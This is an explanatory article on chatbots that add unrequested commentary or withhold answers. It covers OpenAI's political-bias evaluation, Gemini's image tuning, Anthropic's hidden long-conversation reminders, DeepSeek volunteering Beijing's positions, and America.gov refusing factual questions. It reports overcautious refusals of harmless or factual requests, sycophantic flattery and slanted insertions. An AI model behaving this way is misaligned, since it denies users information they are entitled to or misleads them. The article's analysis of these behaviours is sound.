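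OpenAI's own measurements suggest that shorter answers do not have to be less accurate. When the company made GPT-5.6 Sol more focused in August, it claimed a 68% lower error rate on internal tests, Digital Trends reports. With Luna, OpenAI reported that health scores fell by up to 4.4 points. But according to the technology site Mixed, cited by Infobae, the announcement included no sample conversations or comparative results on flattery, so readers cannot tell how much less Luna flatters its users.

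### OpenAI's test for political bias

Flattery can also be political, as when a chatbot avoids arguing with an angry user by adopting the user's anger and politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test that covers this, along with opinions that the model presents as its own. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, which the company took from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural disputes such as gender roles and parenting.

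Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On border policy, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins, "Our country is being invaded". Some questions resemble those people ordinarily ask, while others are deliberately provocative.

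OpenAI looked for five kinds of bias:

- *User invalidation*: dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- *User escalation*: repeating and amplifying the political stance in the question.
- *Personal political expression*: presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- *Asymmetric coverage*: emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for only one.
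- *Political refusals*: declining to discuss a political question without a valid reason.

The first three often insert commentary into an answer. An answer about the cost of border controls doesn't need a remark about the user's choice of words, a show of shared outrage or a verdict on immigration. Asymmetric coverage usually slants an answer, and a refusal leaves something out. Personal political expression is sometimes requested. According to AiNews, 20.8% of the test questions sought opinions or interpretations, so the scores combine requested and unrequested opinions.

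A second model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the standard and used them to check the grader. Even these answers did not score zero under the strict rubric.

OpenAI tested two older models, GPT-4o and o3, and two newer ones, GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking, for political bias. The worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral and slightly slanted questions produced little or no bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The bias mostly took the form of personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalation. The models rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view.

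That last result is only slightly relevant to the complaints about lecturing, because the test counts a dismissal only if it is political and goes beyond factual disagreement. An unnecessary caveat about diet or grammar would not affect the score.

### What "under 0.01%" means

OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias, or fewer than 100,000 in every billion.

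OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's daily number of responses with the estimate, but it had said in April 2025 that 500 million people used the chatbot each week. If each of them received an average of two responses a day, ChatGPT would have produced a billion responses daily, of which up to 100,000 would be biased under the estimate. At five responses a day, the maximum would be 250,000. The true number could be far lower, since OpenAI reported only an upper limit.

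The percentage covers every response, including recipes, computer code and homework. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. Someone who discusses politics with ChatGPT needs to know the rate among political answers. If 1% of all responses were political and every biased response was among them, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean 1% of political answers were biased. If only 0.1% of responses were political, the same overall rate would mean 10% were.

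OpenAI described its sample of responses as representative but did not give its size. By a common statistical rule, a company that found no biased responses would need to have examined about 30,000 to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01%. OpenAI also did not state what score counted as a sign of bias, which matters because even the reference answers score above zero.

### A company grading its own model

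OpenAI wrote the questions, the definition of bias, the reference answers and the grader's instructions. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models under test. If it classifies a certain framing as neutral, it may use that framing in its answers and fail to penalise it when grading. Checking the grader against OpenAI's reference answers would not reveal the problem if their writers also considered the framing neutral. The 30% improvement could be real without covering biases that OpenAI and its models fail to detect.

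Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that OpenAI frames the work as being about objectivity, but that a closer reading suggests something else. As his title implies, part of the test measures whether the model goes along with the user's political views. This is worth measuring, but a model could resist every user's politics equally and still have a slant of its own.

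The test also left out answers that use web search, where the choice of sources can introduce a slant. Its detailed results are for American English, though OpenAI said early results elsewhere showed the same main kinds of bias.

Outside evidence gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's scores. Harrison (2025) reports on a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. The study preceded the GPT-5 models and measured what readers perceived, so it does not contradict those scores. However, it used judgements by people of different politics who did not write the standard, which OpenAI's method lacks. Anthropic has a test that compares a model's answers to paired requests, and applies it to rival models as well as Claude. With that test, OpenAI would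 not be grading its own models, but Anthropic has a conflict of interest as a competitor.

OpenAI's results are also out of date. The company removed GPT-4o and both GPT-5 models from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3's removal for that August, so none of the published scores are for models that ChatGPT users now get by default. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it looked forward to sharing more results in the coming months, but it has apparently not published scores for the GPT-6 models on the same questions.

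## Hidden text added to the user's request: Gemini and Claude

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's manner mostly by retraining the model. A company can also leave the model unchanged and alter the user's message before it reaches the model. The model then answers a request the user did not write, while the screen shows only the user's own words. In February 2024, many users suspected Google of doing this with its chatbot Gemini. Anthropic has confirmed that it does this with Claude. Both companies wanted to correct real faults, but both ended up with answers that users found baffling or insulting.

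### How software changes a request

In the two invented examples below, the chatbot's software has added a sentence or two to the user's message. The user sees only the left-hand column.

| What the user typed | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Draw a medieval English king at dinner with his court. | Draw a medieval English king at dinner with his court. Show people of several ethnic backgrounds. |
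| Here is chapter nine. Does the ending work? | Here is chapter nine. Does the ending work? Point out flaws in the person's ideas. If the person seems to be losing touch with reality, tell them. |

The novelist in the second example may get a useful critique followed by a worried remark about how real the haunted house seems to have become. If she asks the chatbot why it made the remark, it may reply that she requested it.

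Even with a system prompt, companies have a practical reason to attach text to a user's message. The system prompt comes at the beginning of the input, so after a hundred messages it is a small and distant part of what the model reads. A sentence at the end of the latest message comes right before the reply and tends to influence it more. The software can also add the sentence selectively, for instance once a conversation passes a certain length or when a *classifier*, a small model that scans messages for particular content, flags something.

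The model still has to work out whether the added sentence applies to the user's request. Grok got this badly wrong when it made remarks about South Africa because of an instruction that had nothing to do with the question.

### Gemini's pictures of people

At the start of February 2024, Google enabled Gemini to generate pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically implausible pictures. Gizmodo (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with apparent refusals to draw white people. Google turned the feature off on 22 February and published an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

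Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google senior vice president in charge of Search and other products, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to share one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Of the two faults he described, only this one resembles an insertion. The other was that the model had, over time, become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

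Google was trying to avoid a real problem. An image generator learns from captioned pictures, and if most pictures captioned "doctor" show white men, it will draw white men for nearly everyone who asks for a doctor. A picture of a doctor has to show somebody, so no choice is neutral, and varying the person doesn't contradict the request. But a request for a Viking or a German soldier of 1943 already implies what most such people looked like. Raghavan agreed that Gemini should respect a historical setting, just as it should respect the details a user specifies, as in "a white veterinarian with a dog".

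Google did not confirm that it had added hidden text, and "tuning" could mean further training, standing instructions or software that rewrote requests. Many users inferred that Gemini was adding words such as "diverse" to their requests. This was reasonable, because Google had built the feature on a separate image model, Imagen 2, and software could have added words before requests reached it. An instruction attached to every request would also explain why Gemini handled requests for Vikings the same way as requests for dog walkers. But training could have produced the same pictures. Sending a user's exact words straight to Imagen 2 would have helped to separate the two explanations. If Imagen 2 had then drawn historically plausible Vikings, the likely cause would have been something that Gemini added.

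Gemini's insertion was visual, which makes it harder to test, because nobody can delete a soldier's ancestry without changing the rest of the picture. The closest equivalent is to ask whether showing a different person would have made the picture more accurate, and for a picture of the German army in 1943 it usually would have. Although the pictures contained no written opinion, many viewers took them as Google's comment on history. The US government later used pictures like these to justify its rule on ideological neutrality in AI.

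Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature came back. In late August 2024, Google began letting Gemini generate pictures of people again, using a newer model, Imagen 3, and starting with paying subscribers. Raghavan's explanation did not include the instructions or training examples involved, so outsiders still cannot tell which part of the system changed the pictures.

### What Anthropic added to long conversations

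Anthropic has confirmed more about Claude. In late summer 2025, users complained that Claude turned cold and critical partway through long conversations and sometimes commented on their mental health. Some could read Claude's "thinking", the text the model writes before its reply, and found references to instructions they had not given.

In the system prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 that were on its website in October 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". The company might therefore add a set of reminders to the end of the user's message. Claude should follow the reminders if they were relevant and otherwise continue normally.

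Anthropic did not publish the reminder with the prompts, so its wording comes from users. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes four passages that appeared in Claude's thinking. Three are instructions to evaluate theories critically and point out flaws, to give honest feedback even when the person may not want to hear it, and not to open a reply by calling an idea good, fascinating or profound. The fourth concerns people who show signs of "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality". Other users have posted longer copies that also cover emojis and role play.

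All four passages match the system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, so Anthropic very likely wrote them. The match is weaker evidence that the reminder contained them, because a model can also quote its system prompt while thinking. But users reported the text under Anthropic's own name for the reminder and saw it appear mid-conversation, so their account is probably right.

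The published version of the passage on mental health is longer than Fitzgerald's quotation. It instructs Claude to share its concerns "explicitly and openly without either sugar coating them or being infantilizing", and allows it to suggest that the person talk to a professional. Claude should stay vigilant even if the conversation starts with "seemingly harmless thinking". This nearly requires unrequested remarks, since people who are losing touch with reality rarely ask a chatbot to point it out. The same text also bans opening with praise, a common unrequested remark, so it could make Claude flatter people less while commenting more on their state of mind.

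The published prompts do not show when Anthropic introduced the reminder or how long a conversation must be to trigger it. It is also unclear whether the wording stayed the same when the models changed. The published prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 no longer included the passages on flattery and critical evaluation, so if the reminder kept its old wording, it introduced rules that had not applied at the start of the conversation. Users would then have noticed a change in Claude's manner partway through, as many of them described.

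### The case for a reminder

Anthropic says only that the hidden text is meant to help Claude keep to its instructions. The wording suggests the company is specifically worried that a chatbot and a user can talk each other into false beliefs over many hours.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), a study of how earlier conversation affects models' responses to delusional beliefs, uses the term "AI-associated delusions", which leaves open whether the chatbot caused them. The AI often becomes part of the delusion. Some people in documented cases had earlier psychotic or mood disorders, used stimulants, were isolated or slept badly, while others had no psychiatric history. The study cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, and research by Sharma and colleagues that found comparable rates of severe "reality distortion potential" in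 Claude.

The scale of the problem is uncertain. A researcher interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2026) complained that people now apply the label "AI psychosis" to anything involving AI, and that this drowns out the stories of people who may be in real danger.

Tests by Anthropic suggest that longer conversations are harder for its models. Opus 4.1, the model Anthropic offered in August 2025, responded appropriately 97.2% of the time when a single message about suicide or self-harm showed clear risk, but only 56% of the time in scenarios that ran over several messages. For Opus 4.5, a later model, the figures were 98.6% and 86%. The scenarios differed between the two tests, so length alone may not explain the gap, but Opus 4.1's gap of 41 percentage points is a good reason to look for a remedy.

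Anthropic also had its newer models continue real conversations that older ones had begun, including some in which Claude may have been sycophantic. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of these conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. The low figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic did not select only conversations that had gone wrong. The company attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushback. It found that this pushback "can sometimes feel excessive to the user" and says it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5.

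These tests concern what the models learned in training. Anthropic's account of its protective measures covers the system prompt, reinforcement learning and a crisis banner, but does not mention the reminder. Neither the company nor its critics appear to have published a comparison of the same long conversations with and without the reminder. Anyone with access to Claude's API could attempt this comparison using the wording that users copied.

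### The complaints

In September 2025, a writer for Codependent AI, a website about relationships with AI companions, reported that Claude had treated the persona she relied on as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. She said this happened at three in the morning, when she was in a vulnerable state. Her description is not enough to tell whether Claude made a mistake or did what Anthropic intended.

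Fitzgerald describes a different kind of failure. He quotes a user whose long conversations with Claude all turned into discussions of how annoying the reminders were. He also says the reminder text appeared several times while he was working on his article, including just after he had criticised it. If Claude raised the subject, the reminders were diverting conversations they were meant to keep on course.

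His article is a polemic and contains no measurements. The passages he quotes are instructions for Claude to respond to signs of illness and to weigh ideas critically. The idea that long conversations are "inherently suspicious" is his own interpretation, though a user who sees the instructions appear only after hours of work could easily draw the same conclusion.

As with ChatGPT's needless corrections, a sensible instruction can offend many people when few of them need the remark. At OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, 7 of every 10,000 people in long conversations would show signs of psychosis or mania. If Claude spoke up in all 7 cases and also, wrongly, to 1% of everyone else, it would make about 100 misplaced remarks. People in trouble are probably more common in very long conversations, but even at ten times the rate, Claude would be right about 70 people and wrong about 99. Complaints could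 therefore outnumber the crises Claude catches, though the instruction may still be worthwhile because one missed crisis can do far more damage than an unwelcome remark.

### What changed after 2025

Anthropic kept the reminder and revised the instructions around it. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), the Spanish-language page for that model, marks the changes between versions. In the prompt of 18 January 2026, the sentence about the reminder's purpose is marked as a change. The statement that reasonable disagreements with Claude "should not be considered detachment from reality" is not marked, so it was apparently in place by 24 November 2025, though it is missing from the October prompts. This statement directly addresses one of the complaints, but Anthropic has not linked it to them.

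The table compares the published prompts, ending with Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Model and date of the prompt | The reminder | Signs of mental illness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, October 2025 | Not mentioned | Share concerns explicitly; watch for "escalating detachment from reality" |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | May appear at the end of the person's message | Same as Opus 4.1 |
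| Opus 4.5, January 2026 | One of six kinds of reminder or warning | Share concerns openly; reasonable disagreement is not a sign |
| Opus 5, November 2026 | Still one of six | Also: Claude cannot diagnose anyone |

Judging by their names, the other five kinds concern images, cybersecurity, ethics, intellectual property and the system. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), which contains the April prompt for Opus 4.7, says that Anthropic may send one because the person's message triggered a classifier or because "some other condition has been met", but does not name the other conditions. Codependent AI relays a claim, which Anthropic has not confirmed, that the company made the long-conversation reminder much gentler after protests in late 2025.

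Training may have made the reminder less necessary. Anthropic reported that its three 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions in simulated conversations of dozens of exchanges. Its own models played the user and graded the results. The company has not explained why it still needs the added text.

Claude has since made another kind of unrequested remark about users' welfare, telling them to go to sleep. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of people on Reddit who had received this advice, with reports going back months, and wrote that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand the cause. A reminder added late in a conversation is an obvious possible cause, but none of the wording that users copied in 2025 mentions sleep. In its published prompts from early 2026,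 Anthropic asked Claude to care for the person's "mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation", which might encourage bedtime advice. Training might also encourage it, and would be the better explanation if the remarks also occurred through the API, where the prompts for Anthropic's own apps do not apply.

### Whether users should see the added text

Companies have fair reasons to keep protective text hidden. Most people do not want to read a policy notice under every message, and the exact wording of a safeguard would help someone trying to get around it. A block of text about psychosis could also frighten a person in distress.

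Hiding the text also causes problems. A writer whose chatbot suddenly criticizes her chapters may conclude that they have become worse. She cannot correct a mistaken suspicion if she doesn't know that the company raised it. If she shares a screenshot, it will show her question and Claude's answer, but not the instruction added to her question.

Fitzgerald has the opposite objection, that users could see the reminder at all. He compares this to a restaurant manager announcing over an intercom that the waiter should stop being friendly to table seven. He wants such safeguards to operate invisibly, but he also asks Anthropic to tell users what changes and why, and to get their consent. These demands conflict, because if Anthropic had hidden the text completely, Claude would still have changed its manner and users could not have found out why. His request for notice and consent is the stronger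 part of his case.

Publishing system prompts helps only a little here. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of its core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions used in other chats. A reader can learn that a long-conversation reminder exists, but not its wording in a particular chat or when it was added.

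Anthropic already handles a more serious danger more openly. When a classifier detects signs of suicidal thoughts, Anthropic shows a banner on Claude's website with helplines and other support. The user can see that the company added the banner and can ignore it if it is mistaken. A short notice that Claude had received a reminder because the conversation was long would work the same way, and an image generator could display the reworded request next to the picture.

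Hidden reminders are becoming easier for other companies to use. A test feature labelled August 2026 lets developers who build on Anthropic's Claude add a system message that applies to a single turn and is then removed from the model's input. This is clearer than attaching text to the user's message, because the reminder is marked as coming from the operator. Users still don't see it unless the developer shows it to them.

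## Government positions in chatbot answers: DeepSeek and America.gov

Google and Anthropic adjusted their chatbots for their own reasons, but governments can also influence a chatbot by regulating the company behind it or running the service themselves. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot sometimes stated Beijing's position when answering questions unrelated to China. America.gov, which the Trump administration launched on 29 September 2026, contradicted the president when people asked about his claims, and within hours it was refusing to answer some of the same questions.

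### What DeepSeek volunteered

NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, tested DeepSeek's chatbot days after its release on 20 January 2025. It reused prompts it had put to ten Western chatbots the month before, based on ten false claims in the news (Wang, Lin and Sadeghi, 2025, *DeepSeek Debuts with 83 Percent ‘Fail Rate’*). ThePrint reports that there were 30 prompts, three per claim, and that the subjects included the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243.

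DeepSeek repeated the false claim in 9 of its 30 answers (30%), gave a non-answer in 16 (53%) and debunked the claim in 5 (17%). The 83% "fail rate" combines the first two groups and is mostly non-answers. The Decoder points out that DeepSeek was among the better chatbots when only repeated falsehoods are counted. The 11 results on this measure ranged from about 3% to 80%.

According to NewsGuard, quoted in Fortune (2025), DeepSeek relayed the Chinese government's position on three of the ten false claims "without being asked anything relating to China". One of the three concerned the Azerbaijani crash. The Decoder reports that in some answers the chatbot wrote "we" when giving Beijing's views. These are clear editorial insertions, since someone checking a rumour about an Azerbaijani airliner has not asked for Beijing's view and does not need it.

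Somewhere between 3 and 9 of the 30 answers contained Beijing's position. NewsGuard's statement covers three claims, each tested with three prompts, and would be true even if only one answer per claim contained that position.

NewsGuard published a second audit the next day, *Chinese Chatbot Phenom is a Disinformation Machine* (Wang, Sadeghi and Lin, 2025), which tested DeepSeek on 15 false claims, five each from China, Russia and Iran. DeepSeek framed 60% of its responses from the Chinese government's perspective. That perspective is at least relevant to the Chinese claims, but if NewsGuard used the same number of prompts for each claim, only a third of the responses were about those. In that case, at least 40% of the responses to the Russian and Iranian claims also took that perspective. None of the ten Western chatbots did so, though NewsGuard tested them on only three claims.

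"Framed from the perspective" is a looser standard than volunteering a position. It could include an answer that stays on topic but favours Beijing in its wording, so 60% is probably too high an estimate of how often DeepSeek volunteered the government's position. Outsiders also can't repeat the audits exactly, because NewsGuard's database of claims is proprietary. DeepSeek did not respond to NewsGuard's questions about the first audit.

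Both audits are too old to show how DeepSeek's current models behave. NewsGuard planned to include DeepSeek in its later monthly audits, but without naming the chatbot behind each result, so the public could not use them to check whether DeepSeek was repeating government positions less often.

Other early tests used questions about China itself. Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025), an edited version of a Hong Kong Free Press report, found that DeepSeek repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions when asked about the 2019 Hong Kong protests and the status of Taiwan. Those answers were slanted, but the users had raised the subjects.

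### Telling the model from the service

The audits do not show how Beijing's position got into the answers. Deccan Herald notes that DeepSeek has to comply with Chinese censorship. Its chatbot declines sensitive questions about Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The company could meet such requirements through post-training, or through instructions and filters in its app.

General training data could also be responsible. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a study that American researchers published in *Nature* in May 2026. When they asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one if they asked in English, but that it depends on the definition if they asked in Chinese. The researchers concluded that governments' influence over non-English text can carry over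 into models trained on it. They found no evidence that any government had influenced chatbots this way on purpose.

DeepSeek lets people download its models, which makes it possible to separate training from the app. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware gets whatever DeepSeek's training put into it, but none of the instructions, hidden text or filters that the app adds. A fair comparison needs some care:

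- The tester has to use the same version in both places. The small DeepSeek models that fit on a laptop are different models from the one in the app.
- Web search should be off.
- The questions should not mention China.
- The people who mark the answers should not know which system wrote them.

Suppose the app gives Beijing's position unprompted in 120 of 1,000 answers. If the downloaded model does so in 110, nearly all of the behavior comes from training. If the number drops to 5, something in the app is needed to trigger it. Sometimes the app shows an answer and then replaces it with a stock refusal, which suggests that a filter checks the text after the model has written it.

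This comparison cannot separate the effects of general training from those of post-training. To do that, the tester would also need the version of the model from before post-training, which some developers publish.

NewsGuard's tests of the chatbot only hint at the cause. An Azerbaijani plane crash should not trigger a filter for forbidden subjects, and such a filter would block an answer rather than write a diplomatic statement, so training or a standing instruction is more likely. The crash also happened in December 2024, and the chatbot's own answers put the limit of its information at October 2023. Without information about the crash, the model may have defaulted to the phrases that Chinese officials use about foreign disasters, which would also explain the "we".

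### Refusing to criticise a government

Adding a government's opinion to an answer is different from refusing to criticise that government. Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, examined refusals in a study released in July 2026. ABC News reports that the board asked ten commercial models seven questions, including requests for critical pamphlets and limericks. The models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan and the United States than in China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand, where the law restricts such criticism. Claude would write a pamphlet against Trump but not against the Thai king. The board could not determine what caused the difference.

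The board's results don't measure how often chatbots volunteer official positions, because a model might write every pamphlet and still bring up Beijing's views in an answer about an air crash. The results are closer to what happened with America.gov, where reporters complained of missing answers.

### America.gov's first two days

America.gov answers questions about federal services and information, using official sources. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, operates it jointly with the Office of Management and Budget. Cameron reports in the New York Times article *Trump launches government chatbot that contradicts some of his claims* that neither agency responded to requests for comment.

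Trump called the America.gov chatbot "damn good" when he unveiled it on Tuesday, 29 September. Reporters immediately tested it on his claims. When asked whether Trump had won the 2020 election, it said that Joe Biden had, by 306 electoral votes to 232. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Trump's New America.gov AI Chatbot Say About His Claims* summarises CNN's fact check, in which the chatbot also denied that grocery prices had fallen since January 2025 and that Trump had inherited the worst inflation in American history. Cameron found that it contradicted him on who pays for tariffs.

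The America.gov chatbot gave Trump's position where official sources did, for instance by using the name "Gulf of America". It was also already declining some questions as political.

The answers then began to change. The table combines several reports. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, covered the launch for the Associated Press, and Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, asked the same question throughout the day. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) relays the findings of Daniel Dale, CNN's fact-checker. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) is an AFP report.

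| Time (US Eastern) | Subject | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | Grocery prices | Contradicted Trump | Legum |
| Tuesday, during Trump's speech | 2020 election | Refused | Weissert |
| Tuesday afternoon | Grocery prices | Refused | Legum |
| Tuesday evening | Similar questions | Answered again | Legum |
| Wednesday, about 9:15 a.m. | 2020 election, 6 January attack, Barack Obama's birthplace | Refused | Lotz |
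| Wednesday morning | "Worst inflation" claim | Refused | Raw Story |
| Wednesday, time not given | "Worst inflation" claim | Contradicted Trump | The Straits Times |
| Wednesday, late afternoon | The three subjects from 9:15 a.m. | Answered again | Lotz |

The chatbot's answers disappeared and came back twice in two days, at different times for different users, though many headlines reported that it had stopped correcting Trump. On Wednesday morning, while Lotz was getting refusals, a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won. Wording also made a difference in Jacksonville, where asking plainly who won produced a different response than asking what federal sources say.

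The two inflation results do not necessarily conflict. Dale asked about the inflation Trump inherited in January 2025, while AFP, perhaps hours later, asked about inflation under Biden.

The White House said that it would continue to update America.gov to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information". In the longer statement that Cameron quotes, it added that the president and his administration "have been clear" about the 2020 election and that foreigners would ultimately bear the cost of tariffs. The White House stood by claims that its chatbot had contradicted using federal data. It did not say whether anyone had changed the chatbot's instructions.

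### Possible causes of the change

There is no known official explanation. Lotz quotes David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, who suggests several innocent explanations. A factual question on a charged subject may be so close to what the model treats as "too political" that chance decides the outcome. Gemini and Grok may handle such a question differently. The site may also reuse stored answers, which by its own account can happen for up to two hours.

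The refusals on Wednesday morning probably came from a change that affected all the questions, such as a different instruction, filter, or choice of model. A switch of models could have been routine maintenance. Random refusals combined with stored replies could also look like censorship. If the model refuses a question one time in five and the site stores the first reply for two hours, everyone who asks in the same words will get a refusal in one of every five such periods. But each question would have to be refused separately. At that rate, the three questions Lotz asked that morning would all be refused together about once in 125 times, and Dale reported refusals on "numerous other topics" the same morning.

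The refusals tended to include the sentence "I do not provide political commentary" with an ending fitted to the question. For Lotz, the ending was "including election results". In The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies*, a question about cuts to foreign aid produced "or estimates of deaths from legislation". A fixed notice would not have varied like this, so a model probably wrote the refusals while following an instruction about political commentary. The chatbot was already refusing questions at launch, so such an instruction may have existed from the start, and someone may have widened it later.

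Dale and The New Republic both inferred that the administration had changed the chatbot to protect Trump, and the headline on Weissert's report blames the White House outright. The refusals began during an embarrassing launch and covered the embarrassing subjects, which supports that inference. The chatbot later resumed answering, which fits less well unless officials were trying out one restriction after another. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that probability could be the cause, but that the guardrails could also be aligning the output with what the president or his party wants.

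Outsiders can compare America.gov's answers with those of Gemini and Grok, much as they can compare DeepSeek's app with its downloaded model. But only the operator can show whether it changed anything that week, by publishing dated versions of its instructions and a record of which model produced each answer. The chatbot replied to Axios that it could not "share or reconstruct internal instructions".

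### A correction, a refusal and an editorial decision

The corrections on launch day answered questions that users had asked, so they were not editorial insertions. A person who asks whether Trump won in 2020 has asked for the fact that he lost, however unwelcome that fact is to the government that runs the site. The refusals weren't insertions either, although calling a certified vote count "political commentary" comes close to a judgement that nobody requested.

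If the GSA or the budget office did change the instructions, it made an editorial decision about what the public can learn from a government service, just as it would have by ordering the chatbot to praise a policy. The decision might be defensible, since a public body could reasonably want to keep a guide to benefits and forms out of arguments about elections, especially when federal purchasing rules call for ideologically neutral AI. But the operator has not given a reason, so people can't judge it. If no one changed anything, the operator launched a service whose answer about a presidential election depended on when and how people asked.

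The boundary also limited the chatbot's ability to do its own job. On Tuesday, a user asked how many people would lose Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other services because of Trump's 2025 budget law. The chatbot cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034. The next day, The New Republic reports, it refused to estimate how legislation would change Medicaid "or other benefits". The administration plans to let people complete applications and renewals through America.gov from early 2027. Many more of the questions will then come from people who depend on those programmes.

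## What happens to trust when users notice

Unrequested commentary can damage one kind of trust in a chatbot without affecting another. Someone who renews their health coverage through America.gov may believe that the administration slants the chatbot's answers but still use it because it is the quickest way to complete the form. Someone else may like a chatbot but check every figure it gives. Researchers can therefore miss the damage if they ask only whether people "trust" a chatbot.

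### Competence, motives and reliance

*Trust in competence* is the belief that a chatbot's answers are correct and useful. *Trust in motives* is the belief that the answers serve no hidden purpose. A chatbot has no purposes in the ordinary sense, so users are mostly judging its operator. *Reliance* is whether people act on the answers, check them first or stop asking.

An unrequested opinion can lower a user's trust in a chatbot's motives without changing how much the user relies on its answers. Suppose a user asks for train times to Leeds and gets them, along with a complaint about the rail unions. The user may decide that someone is using the chatbot to campaign, but still catch one of the trains it listed, having no new reason to doubt the times. If the remark had been about goblins, the user might have suspected a malfunction instead and checked the times elsewhere.

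Gulati and Oliver start from a similar distinction between ability, benevolence and integrity, which comes from research on how people judge whether to trust each other. They also separate the trust people feel from the trust a system deserves. Fluent, polite writing can win trust even when it is inaccurate. A drop in trust after an unrequested opinion or comment therefore isn't always harmful, because some users may have trusted the chatbot too much before.

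Four experiments partly measured how noticing a chatbot's unrequested commentary affects users' trust. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people debate an issue with a chatbot that agreed with them, opposed them or gave both sides. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied a chatbot's agreement and its praise separately. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) put advertisements into a chatbot's answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an experiment in which Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked Americans to judge the political slant of models' answers.

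| Experiment | Trust in competence | Trust in motives | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Combined with motives in one score | Combined with competence in one score | Whether people changed their position |
| Sun and Wang | Ratings such as reliable, informed, expert | Whether answers seemed sincere | Only the stated intention to use the chatbot |
| Tang and colleagues | Credibility and helpfulness | Neutrality and manipulation | Follow-up questions, clicks and stated plans |
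| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Perceived quality of the answer | Perceived slant | Only the stated interest in using the model |

### Chatbots that take a side

Song and colleagues recruited students through the messaging service Telegram and analysed results from 83 of them. Each student talked with a chatbot for five to ten rounds about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbot was built on GPT-3.5, an old model by the time the study appeared. The student then discussed the same question with a member of the research team, who argued against them before moving towards a consensus. The student rated the chatbot only after this second discussion.

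| Chatbot | Participants | Mean trust, 1 to 7 | Changed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave both sides | 29 | 5.49 | 9 (31%) |
| Agreed with the user | 27 | 5.17 | 9 (33%) |
| Opposed the user | 27 | 4.56 | 16 (59%) |

The students trusted the opposing chatbot less than the other two, and the agreeable chatbot scored no higher than the balanced one. The type of chatbot accounted for about 21% of the variation in trust (F(2, 80) = 10.54, p < 0.001), which is a large effect for such a short conversation. The opposing chatbot's score of 4.56 was still above the midpoint of the scale, so the students did not actively distrust it.

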